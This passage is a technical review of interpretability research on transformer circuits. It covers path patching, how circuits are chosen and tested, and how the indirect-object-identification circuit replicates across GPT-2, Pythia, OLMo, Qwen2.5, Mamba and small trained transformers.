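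For new tasks, they advise using a second prompt of the same length that differs in only one or two tokens and has a different right answer, such as "Rome is the capital of" for "Paris is the capital of". An ABC prompt, by contrast, has no right answer. The drawback of a pair like Paris and Rome is that patching hides the parts of the model used for both prompts, such as those that recognise a question about countries. Ye and colleagues made use of this by choosing two prompts that both require addition, so the patches isolate the extra +1.

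Sometimes a suitable second prompt is hard to write. Tang and colleagues used path patching for "put" instructions, but not as their main method for "remove" instructions. "Remove" instructions work through the absence of a signal, and changing them often produces an impossible request. The researchers instead used probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. They erased the information the probes had found and learned that the model marks a removed object as gone from every box.

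This led them to predict a specific mistake. When the hat was in Box 3 and the prompt said to remove it from Box 0, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of cases.

### Removing a signal or restoring it

The IOI search puts corrupted activations into a normal run, but some studies do the reverse. Of the seven circuit and patching studies that Miller and colleagues compare, three restore normal activations in a corrupted run. Oh and Demberg use both methods. They first restored the residual stream at one token and layer at a time to find where this could bring back the original answer. They then used path patching to search for heads, putting corrupted activations into a normal run. The first step tests sufficiency and the second tests necessity, so neither simply confirms the other.

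The direction can be hard to work out from a paper's description. Tang and colleagues write that they chose the heads that "restore" performance, using this score:

(log *p* after patching − log *p* before patching) / log *p* before patching

Log-probabilities are negative, so dividing by a log-probability reverses the sign. If corrupting a helpful head lowers the correct object's probability from 0.5 to 0.25, the score is (−1.39 + 0.69) / (−0.69), or about +1. According to the appendix, the researchers discarded positive scores and ranked the negative ones, which under the printed formula would discard the helpful heads. But their circuits reproduce much of the behaviour, so the code probably uses a different sign. Prakash and colleagues avoid the problem by using ordinary probabilities, for which a harmful patch gives a negative score.

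### How many heads to keep

Path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to include. Prakash and colleagues chose how many to include at each stage, 90 heads in total, and then removed those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72. They kept only heads that help, so their circuit, unlike the IOI circuit, excludes heads that work against the right answer.

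Comparing circuit sizes is risky when the number of starting heads is fixed in advance. For Goat-7B, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, the same researchers started with 200 heads instead of 90 and ended with 175. That choice accounts for much of the difference in size, though they conclude that fine-tuning added components to the circuit.

Some evidence also suggests that the extra heads were useful before fine-tuning. When the researchers kept only Goat's 175 heads in the original Llama-7B, its accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.66 for both the 72-head circuit and the full model. But the 72 heads recovered only 89% of Goat's accuracy, so Goat depends on more than the original circuit.

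A threshold on effect size can exclude heads that matter only in combination. Ye and colleagues kept heads with an effect above 2%. They later tried adding each of the remaining heads to the circuit and found six that together raised its faithfulness from 78.4% to 89%. These six heads had individual effects of about 0.4% to 1.6% in the original search.

The 78.4% is also less impressive than it sounds. Ye and colleagues subtract the logit of the off-by-one answer from that of the ordinary answer. The model's average is 7.17 with ordinary examples and −1.26 with off-by-one examples, and the circuit's average with off-by-one examples is 0.56:

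(7.17 − 0.56) / (7.17 + 1.26) = 78.4%

The circuit covers most of the distance, but its score is still positive, so on average it favors the ordinary sum. At 89%, the score would be about −0.3, which slightly favors the off-by-one answer.

### How the studies tested their circuits

Hanna and colleagues tested the paths in their circuit by giving the normal prompt only to those paths and the 01 prompt to everything else. The score was 72.7%, or about 89% of the full model's. When they reversed the two prompts, it fell to −36.6%, meaning the model put more probability on invalid years than on valid ones. These results support the circuit as a whole but don't show that every connection in it is necessary. Shi and colleagues later found that about half of the connections were dispensable.

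The entity-tracking studies instead kept whole heads and replaced the others with their means. Two of them compared the circuit with random sets of the same number of heads:

| Model and measure | Full model | Circuit | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, accuracy (Prakash and colleagues) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2 9B, accuracy (Oh and Demberg) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-2 9B, margin | 8.87 | 2.76 | −0.57 |
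| Llama-3.2 3B, accuracy | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, margin | 0.84 | 2.32 | −0.80 |

Random heads are an easy baseline to beat. In Llama-7B, guessing among the seven objects would give an accuracy of 0.14, so the random circuits' score of 0.00 means that they rarely output any object from the list. The comparison shows that the chosen heads do something useful, but it can't show that they are the best or only such set.

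A circuit can also have accuracy close to the full model's but a very different margin. The margin in the table measures how strongly the model prefers the right object to the other candidates. In Gemma-2 9B, the circuit keeps 89% of the model's accuracy but only 31% of its margin. In Llama-3.2 3B, the circuit has the same accuracy as the model, but its margin is almost three times the model's.

The Llama-7B circuit has a perfect score, but the completeness test shows a gap between the circuit and the full model. When Prakash and colleagues removed all the heads that copy the object, the full model still had an accuracy of 0.19, while the circuit's fell to 0. They tested random sets and whole groups of heads but did not use the greedy search, which had found the largest gaps for IOI. Ye and colleagues included greedily chosen sets and call their circuit partially complete. Oh and Demberg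 report no completeness test and acknowledge that their circuits may omit backup components.

### What to check in a paper that "used path patching"

- **The receiver.** If there wasn't one, the method was activation patching. The main text may not settle this. Tang and colleagues explain only in an appendix that the heads from one stage become the receivers for the next.
- **What stayed frozen.** The paper should say whether the MLPs could respond, and whether the parts after the receiver could.
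- **The two prompts.** It helps to write out one pair and list what a model would need for both, since the search can't detect it.
- **The direction and sign.** Putting a simple example through the formula, such as a patch that halves the right answer's probability, shows whether the researchers kept the heads they meant to keep.
- **Who chose the size.** For one circuit in Gemma-2-2B, Tang and colleagues added heads until it reached 90% of the model's accuracy. That 90% is a target they set, not independent evidence for the circuit.
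- **Which prompts count.** Tang and colleagues used only prompts on which the model's first predicted object was right. CodeLlama-13B passed this filter 91% of the time but listed a box's full contents correctly only 19% of the time, so the circuit explains the first object and not the whole answer.
- **What the final test kept.** A paper that draws arrows between heads should report a test that cuts all the other arrows, not only one that keeps whole heads.

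## Repeating the IOI analysis in other models and during training

Whether another model has "the same circuit" as GPT-2 small depends on what has to match. It could be:

- **The heads.** The same individual heads do the work. This only makes sense within one model, for example before and after further training, because head 9.9 in one model has no special relation to head 9.9 in another.
- **The types of head.** Different heads play the same roles, such as name mover or S-inhibition head.
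- **The algorithm.** The model detects the repeated name and uses this to avoid that name when it copies one into the output.
- **The share explained.** The circuit accounts for about as much of the behaviour as in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues measured 87%.

One of these can hold without the others. For example, a model could have name movers and S-inhibition heads but get most of its logit difference from other components. The answer also depends on the method, and most replications changed the second prompt, the ablation, or both.

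### GPT-2 medium

Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 16 heads each. A small set of heads again affected the output directly, but not all of them attended to the two names.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick ran the whole backward search on this model. Like Wang and colleagues, they patched paths between heads and let the MLPs recompute. Their second prompt keeps both names but changes who acts. If Robert gives Matthew a ring in the original, Matthew gives Robert the ring in the second. A patch therefore replaces the signal to avoid Robert with a signal to avoid Matthew, whereas patching from an ABC prompt removes the signal.

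The circuit has the same types of head as the original IOI circuit, connected in the same order, so the algorithm also matches. Duplicate token and induction heads feed three S-inhibition heads, which change the queries of name movers in layers 14 to 19. The paper gives no faithfulness score, so we don't know how much of the model's performance on the task this circuit explains.

Negative head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers the score of that name, which helps the model choose the right answer. Its counterparts in GPT-2 small, the negative name movers, lower the score of the right answer instead. Head 19.1 had the largest direct effect of any head, and its queries depend on a mostly different set of earlier heads from those that feed the name movers.

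Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the same heads for a different task. The prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the colour of one of them. In the second prompt, the question is about another object on the list. For each task, the researchers took the most important 2% of heads at each stage of the search. This gave 32 heads, of which 25 (78%) were in both circuits. For the colour task, the model did not use the three S-inhibition heads or head 19.1, and instead used three heads that carry information about the question to the end of the prompt.

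The IOI circuit overlaps much less with the circuits for unrelated tasks. In the same model, it included only 3 of the 18 parts that complete a year with a later one and 4 of the 16 parts that name a country's capital.

GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. Its S-inhibition heads were active on this task but spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads and head 19.1 to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This rise isn't surprising, because the intervention adds information about which answers are wrong. The stronger evidence is that the name movers then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. The link from S-inhibition heads to name movers therefore also works outside the IOI task.

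The IOI and colour tasks shared fewer heads in larger models, but the types of head still matched. In GPT-2 large and XL, the researchers measured only direct effects on the output. Five of the ten strongest heads were the same for both tasks in GPT-2 large, and none were in XL. Four of the ten strongest IOI heads in XL still acted as mover heads on the colour task, however.

### Pythia during training

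The developers of the Pythia language models saved each model at 154 points in training, so researchers can track how a circuit forms. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied how these models learn IOI and three other tasks. It used 70 IOI prompts and, like Merullo and colleagues, paired each with a second prompt in which the other person acts.

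Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, within the first 3% of training, and the models learned IOI at the same time or just afterwards. The models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned it fastest, while those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion learned it at about the same rate as the one with 160 million.

Individual heads didn't always keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Other heads took over, and performance didn't fall.

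To test whether the algorithm also changed, Tigges and colleagues calculated three ratios with path patching at many points in training, in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters:

1. The direct effect on the output of name movers and copy suppression heads (heads that lower the score of a name the model is already predicting), divided by the direct effect of all heads.
2. The effect of the S-inhibition heads on the name movers, divided by the effect of all heads on the name movers.
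3. The effect of induction and duplicate token heads on the S-inhibition heads, divided by the effect of all heads on the S-inhibition heads.

All effects count as absolute values, whether they help or hurt. Suppose two name movers have direct effects of 0.6 and 0.5, a copy suppression head has 0.4, and all other heads together have 0.5. The first ratio is 1.5 / 2.0 = 75%. If the name mover with the effect of 0.6 stops copying names and a new one takes over that effect, the ratio is still 75%.

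The ratios stayed stable once the circuit had formed. The first was above 70%, and the others were generally above 50%. This is good evidence that the algorithm and the types of head can persist while individual heads change.

The evidence is weaker for the early part of the circuit because the rules for classifying heads were loose. A head needed a copy score of only 10% to count as a name mover, compared with more than 95% for the name movers in GPT-2 small. A head counted as an induction or duplicate token head if it scored above average on a test of that behaviour. Many heads unrelated to IOI could pass, although the researchers also inspected attention patterns by hand.

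The circuits weren't identical across model sizes. Pythia-160M used no duplicate token heads, while larger models did. The second prompt also repeats a name, which can hide some of these heads, but the larger models were tested with the same prompts, so this can't fully explain the difference.

Copy suppression heads help Pythia and GPT-2 medium predict the right name, but they hurt GPT-2 small. Their effect depends on what the model is predicting when the signal reaches the head. In GPT-2 small, the name movers have already promoted "Mary", so suppressing the predicted name lowers the right answer's score. In Pythia, both names already have high scores at this point, and the heads mostly suppress "John", which occurs more often.

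For each saved model, Tigges and colleagues also searched automatically for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of performance. Because they set this threshold in advance, these results don't test what share of performance a circuit explains. Larger models tended to need more heads and MLPs to reach the threshold (a correlation of 0.72 for IOI).

### Fine-tuning GPT-2 small

Researchers can compare individual heads in a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 small with the original circuit. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili fine-tuned the model on IOI sentences for up to 100 epochs, or passes through the data. They then searched for the circuit again with the original procedure, including path patching and knockouts.

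They also ran the original 26 heads alone in the fine-tuned model. The last two columns below follow from the gap they report between the new circuit and the original one, assuming the added heads raise the score.

| Epochs | Model's logit difference | New circuit | Original heads | Original heads' share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 5.02 | 79% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 9.30 | 80% |
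| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 13.78 | 89% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 19.08 | 98% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 26.24 | 98% |

This is a match in all four senses. The original heads kept their roles, and by the end of training they accounted for more of the behaviour than before. The new circuits also included extra heads, which had the same roles as existing ones. For example, backup head 10.10 began to act as a regular name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Training also strengthened the negative name movers, even though they lower the score of the right answer.

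Chhabra and colleagues then trained the original model on sentences with wrong answers. In one dataset, the answer was the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five epochs, the logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. The model used the same main heads but a different algorithm. The name movers now promoted the repeated name, the negative name movers suppressed it, and the S-inhibition heads had almost no effect.

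In another dataset, the answer was a random name that did not appear in the sentence. After three epochs of training, the model's top choice for a sentence about John and Mary was still "Mary", but its logit was only 0.3 higher than that of "Elizabeth", which wasn't in the sentence. The S-inhibition heads now reduced attention to both names, and the name movers had stopped copying.

When these damaged models were retrained on correct sentences, their performance recovered. Heads such as 9.9 returned to their old roles and became stronger than at the start. Training on wrong answers had changed what the heads did, but the models relearned the task with the same heads instead of building a new circuit.

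### Different head types in three 1B models

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) disagrees with the suggestion from the GPT-2 and Pythia results that different models solve IOI in much the same way. Xu compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which all use about a billion parameters for each token. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters in total, but it divides them into groups called experts and uses only 8 of the 64 experts at a time.

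Xu chose heads by their attention patterns. For example, the name mover set in each model was five heads that, from the end of the prompt, attended mostly to the indirect object, and the S-inhibition set was five that attended mostly to the subject. Xu then replaced each set's outputs with their average over the IOI prompts. This used no second prompt or receiver, so the test measures each set's total effect, including any resulting changes in later layers.

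The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. An answer counts as correct only if the right name ranks first in the whole vocabulary.

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The most damaging set differed in each model. Xu concludes that the procedure for finding circuits carries over to new models but the circuits don't.

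Tigges and colleagues tested a range of model sizes that includes Pythia 1B, but they froze the other heads to measure direct effects, while Xu let the other heads compensate. The two results therefore don't necessarily conflict. In GPT-2 small, knocking out all three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 5%, so Xu's test would probably have found them unimportant too.

Classifying heads by their attention patterns can also put heads with different roles in the same set. A head that attends from the end of the prompt to the subject might be an S-inhibition head, which changes where name movers attend, or a copy suppression head like 19.1 in GPT-2 medium, which lowers the subject's score directly. Negative name movers could likewise end up in the name mover set.

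The replacement values could also hide an effect, because an average over IOI prompts keeps the information that some name is repeated. This may be one reason ablating the induction heads did so little in all three models.

The choice of measure matters most for OLMoE. The model ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but on about 41% of prompts it ranks some other word above both names. Ablating its S-inhibition heads left accuracy almost unchanged but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Logit difference is the IOI study's measure, and by that measure these heads are important in OLMoE too. The 26-point accuracy gain from ablating previous token heads may have more to do with those other words than with the choice between the names.

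S-inhibition heads, as Xu defines them, therefore matter in all three models by at least one measure. In Pythia 1B, ablating the name movers alone raised accuracy, but ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so these late heads do contribute.

The large effect of previous token heads in Pythia 1B is harder to reconcile with the original circuit. The same ablation left accuracy on the greater-than task unchanged, so the effect isn't just general damage. In GPT-2 small, previous token heads contribute by passing information to induction heads, but ablating Pythia 1B's induction heads lowered accuracy by only 1 point. Pythia 1B's previous token heads may act through another route, or through induction heads missing from Xu's set. Patching paths from the previous token heads to the S-inhibition heads would help distinguish these possibilities.

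Differences in method can't explain all the differences in results. Tigges and colleagues studied only Pythia, so their results don't show that OLMo or OLMoE uses the same circuit. Testing that would require path patching in all three models with the same pairs of prompts. Xu tested only one training run of each model, so some of the differences could be due to random variation in training.

### A conflicting baseline for GPT-2 small

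Xu also reports that GPT-2 small can't do IOI. In Xu's test, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on only 57% of prompts, and ranked it first in the vocabulary on 13%. Wang and colleagues got 99.3% on the first measure, and Zhang and colleagues found a similarly low error rate, so Xu's 57% is almost certainly wrong for standard IOI prompts.

The prompt format is a possible cause. GPT-2's tokenizer normally joins a space to the word that follows it, so " Mary" is a single token. Xu's template is printed with a space after the final "to". If the prompts ended that way, the space would be its own token, and " Mary" would add a second space, which is rare in ordinary text. But the printed space may only be due to typesetting. The three larger models also did well on the same template, although their tokenizers treat spaces similarly.

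Another possibility is that some names were more than one token long. Xu checked that every word was a single token for the three larger models but doesn't mention a check for GPT-2. If the code compared the wrong tokens, it would pick the right name about half the time, which is close to 57%. Running the same code on the original IOI prompts would show whether the problem is in the prompts or in the scoring.

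The error undermines Xu's claim that models need about a billion parameters to solve IOI reliably, but it wouldn't affect the results for the other models.

### Counting heads in Qwen2.5

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared how many ablations it takes to break IOI in Pythia and in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model family. Venkatesh set the values of heads to zero one at a time, starting with the most important, until the logit difference had fallen by 80%. The experiment used no second prompt.

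| Model | Normal logit difference | Ablations needed | Layer of the most important head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.29 | 5 | 8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.41 | 2 | 12 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.55 | 3 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.39 | 1 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.37 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 1 | 0 |

Venkatesh concludes that circuits in Qwen2.5 are more concentrated, and attributes this to grouped query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. But this design also makes the counts hard to compare across models. Each set of values in these Qwen2.5 models serves six or seven heads, so one ablation disables all of them. Pythia's heads don't share values, and ablating only two to five of them broke the task, so the Qwen2.5 circuits are no more concentrated by number of heads.

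The heads in layer 0 may not be specific to IOI. In both of the larger Qwen2.5 models, ablating the same shared values also destroyed the models' ability to recall facts, such as the capital of France. Like GPT-2 small's first MLP, these heads probably help to process the input for many tasks. Venkatesh's control ablated a random head in a middle layer, which doesn't rule out this broader role. Ablating other heads in layer 0 would be a better control. Xu found that removing any five heads from the first layer can badly damage a model on another task.

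The normal logit differences are also surprisingly low. A difference of 0.29 makes the right name only 1.3 times as likely as the wrong one. Xu measured 4.00 for Pythia 1B, far above Venkatesh's figures for smaller and larger Pythia models, so the two studies must differ in their prompts or scoring. With such a low baseline, a change of less than half a logit is enough to count as breaking the circuit in Pythia.

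These results show how easily a few ablations can disrupt the task, but not whether Qwen2.5 has name movers or S-inhibition heads, or whether it uses the same algorithm.

### Mamba, a model without attention heads

Mamba is a recurrent model that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary called its state. It has no attention heads, so only the algorithm and the share explained can match those in the IOI study. Each layer can move information between tokens in two ways. A convolution combines each token with the few before it, and the state carries information over longer distances.

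In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a version of Mamba with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. They used prompts in which two of three named people give something to the third, because they found that prompts with two names were too simple and gave misleading results. The model answered correctly about 96% of the time. For the second prompt, they replaced one name so that the correct answer changed.

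Resampling each layer's input from the second prompt had the largest effect at layers 0 and 39, as did setting each layer's output to zero. To find which layers need to move information between tokens, the researchers blocked this movement in every layer, then restored it one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always the first they needed to restore. Layer 0 did not need to be restored in 82% of cases, so it mostly processes each token separately.

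Further tests showed what layer 39 does:

1. Its convolution shifts information about each name to the next token, much as previous token heads do in GPT-2 small.
2. Its state carries this information to the end of the prompt.
3. It adds what the model needs for the answer to the last token and almost nowhere else.

The researchers could also change the model's answer by editing this layer's activations. They averaged the activations for each name, then subtracted the current name's average and added another name's. This produced the intended answer more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but those from the two positions where names are repeated were much less compatible with them, so earlier layers must already have marked the repeated names.

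This agrees with part of GPT-2 small's algorithm, because Mamba detects repetition early and a later layer moves the answer to the final position. But it doesn't show that Mamba finds the answer by ruling out the repeated names. The role of position may also differ. In GPT-2 small, the signal about where the repeated name first occurred matters more than the signal about which name it is. In Mamba, the first three names are interchangeable, which could mean that the model doesn't store their positions or, as Ensign and Garriga-Alonso note, that it can cope with the wrong position.

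Researchers set an automatic search to keep enough connections for 85% accuracy, and it found a circuit that kept 84% of the normalised logit difference. Because they chose that target, the similarity to the IOI study's 87% is little evidence that the two circuits explain the same share.

### Small transformers trained only on IOI

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of IOI, whereas large language models learn the task along with everything else in their training data. Each input is a start marker, three names and an end marker. The correct answer is "John" after "John Mary Mary" and "Mary" after "John Mary John". With six possible names, there are only 60 different inputs, and the models saw all of them in training.

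The models have no MLPs or layer norm. A model with one layer and one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. Adding a second head to that layer was enough to solve the task perfectly.

Adhikari examined the two heads' attention and compared their outputs with the directions that stand for each name, without using path patching. One head mostly adds both names. The other mostly adds the right name and subtracts the wrong one. If **c** is the right name and **w** is the wrong one, the total is roughly:

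(**c** + **w**) + (**c** − **w**) = 2**c**

Adhikari suggests that the second head finds the name that isn't repeated and attends to it. A one-layer model can't do this, because its query always comes from the same end marker and each key depends only on one name and its position. For a given pair of names, the ratio of attention on the first to attention on the second is therefore the same whichever of them is repeated as the third name.

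A simpler rule, adding the first two names and subtracting the third, also solves the task. For "John Mary Mary", this leaves "John". The rule fits another of Adhikari's results. When all six names had the same embedding, so that only positions differed, the second head attended mostly to the third name.

This model gives the same answers as GPT-2 small without S-inhibition heads or any chain of heads that feed each other. Adhikari argues that GPT-2 small's circuit may be more complicated because the model also has to do many other tasks. That may be true, but the symbolic task is also much easier. The repeated name is always in third place, so the model never has to detect a repetition or work out which words are names. Still, larger models also lower the repeated name's score directly, through head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium and the copy suppression heads in Pythia.
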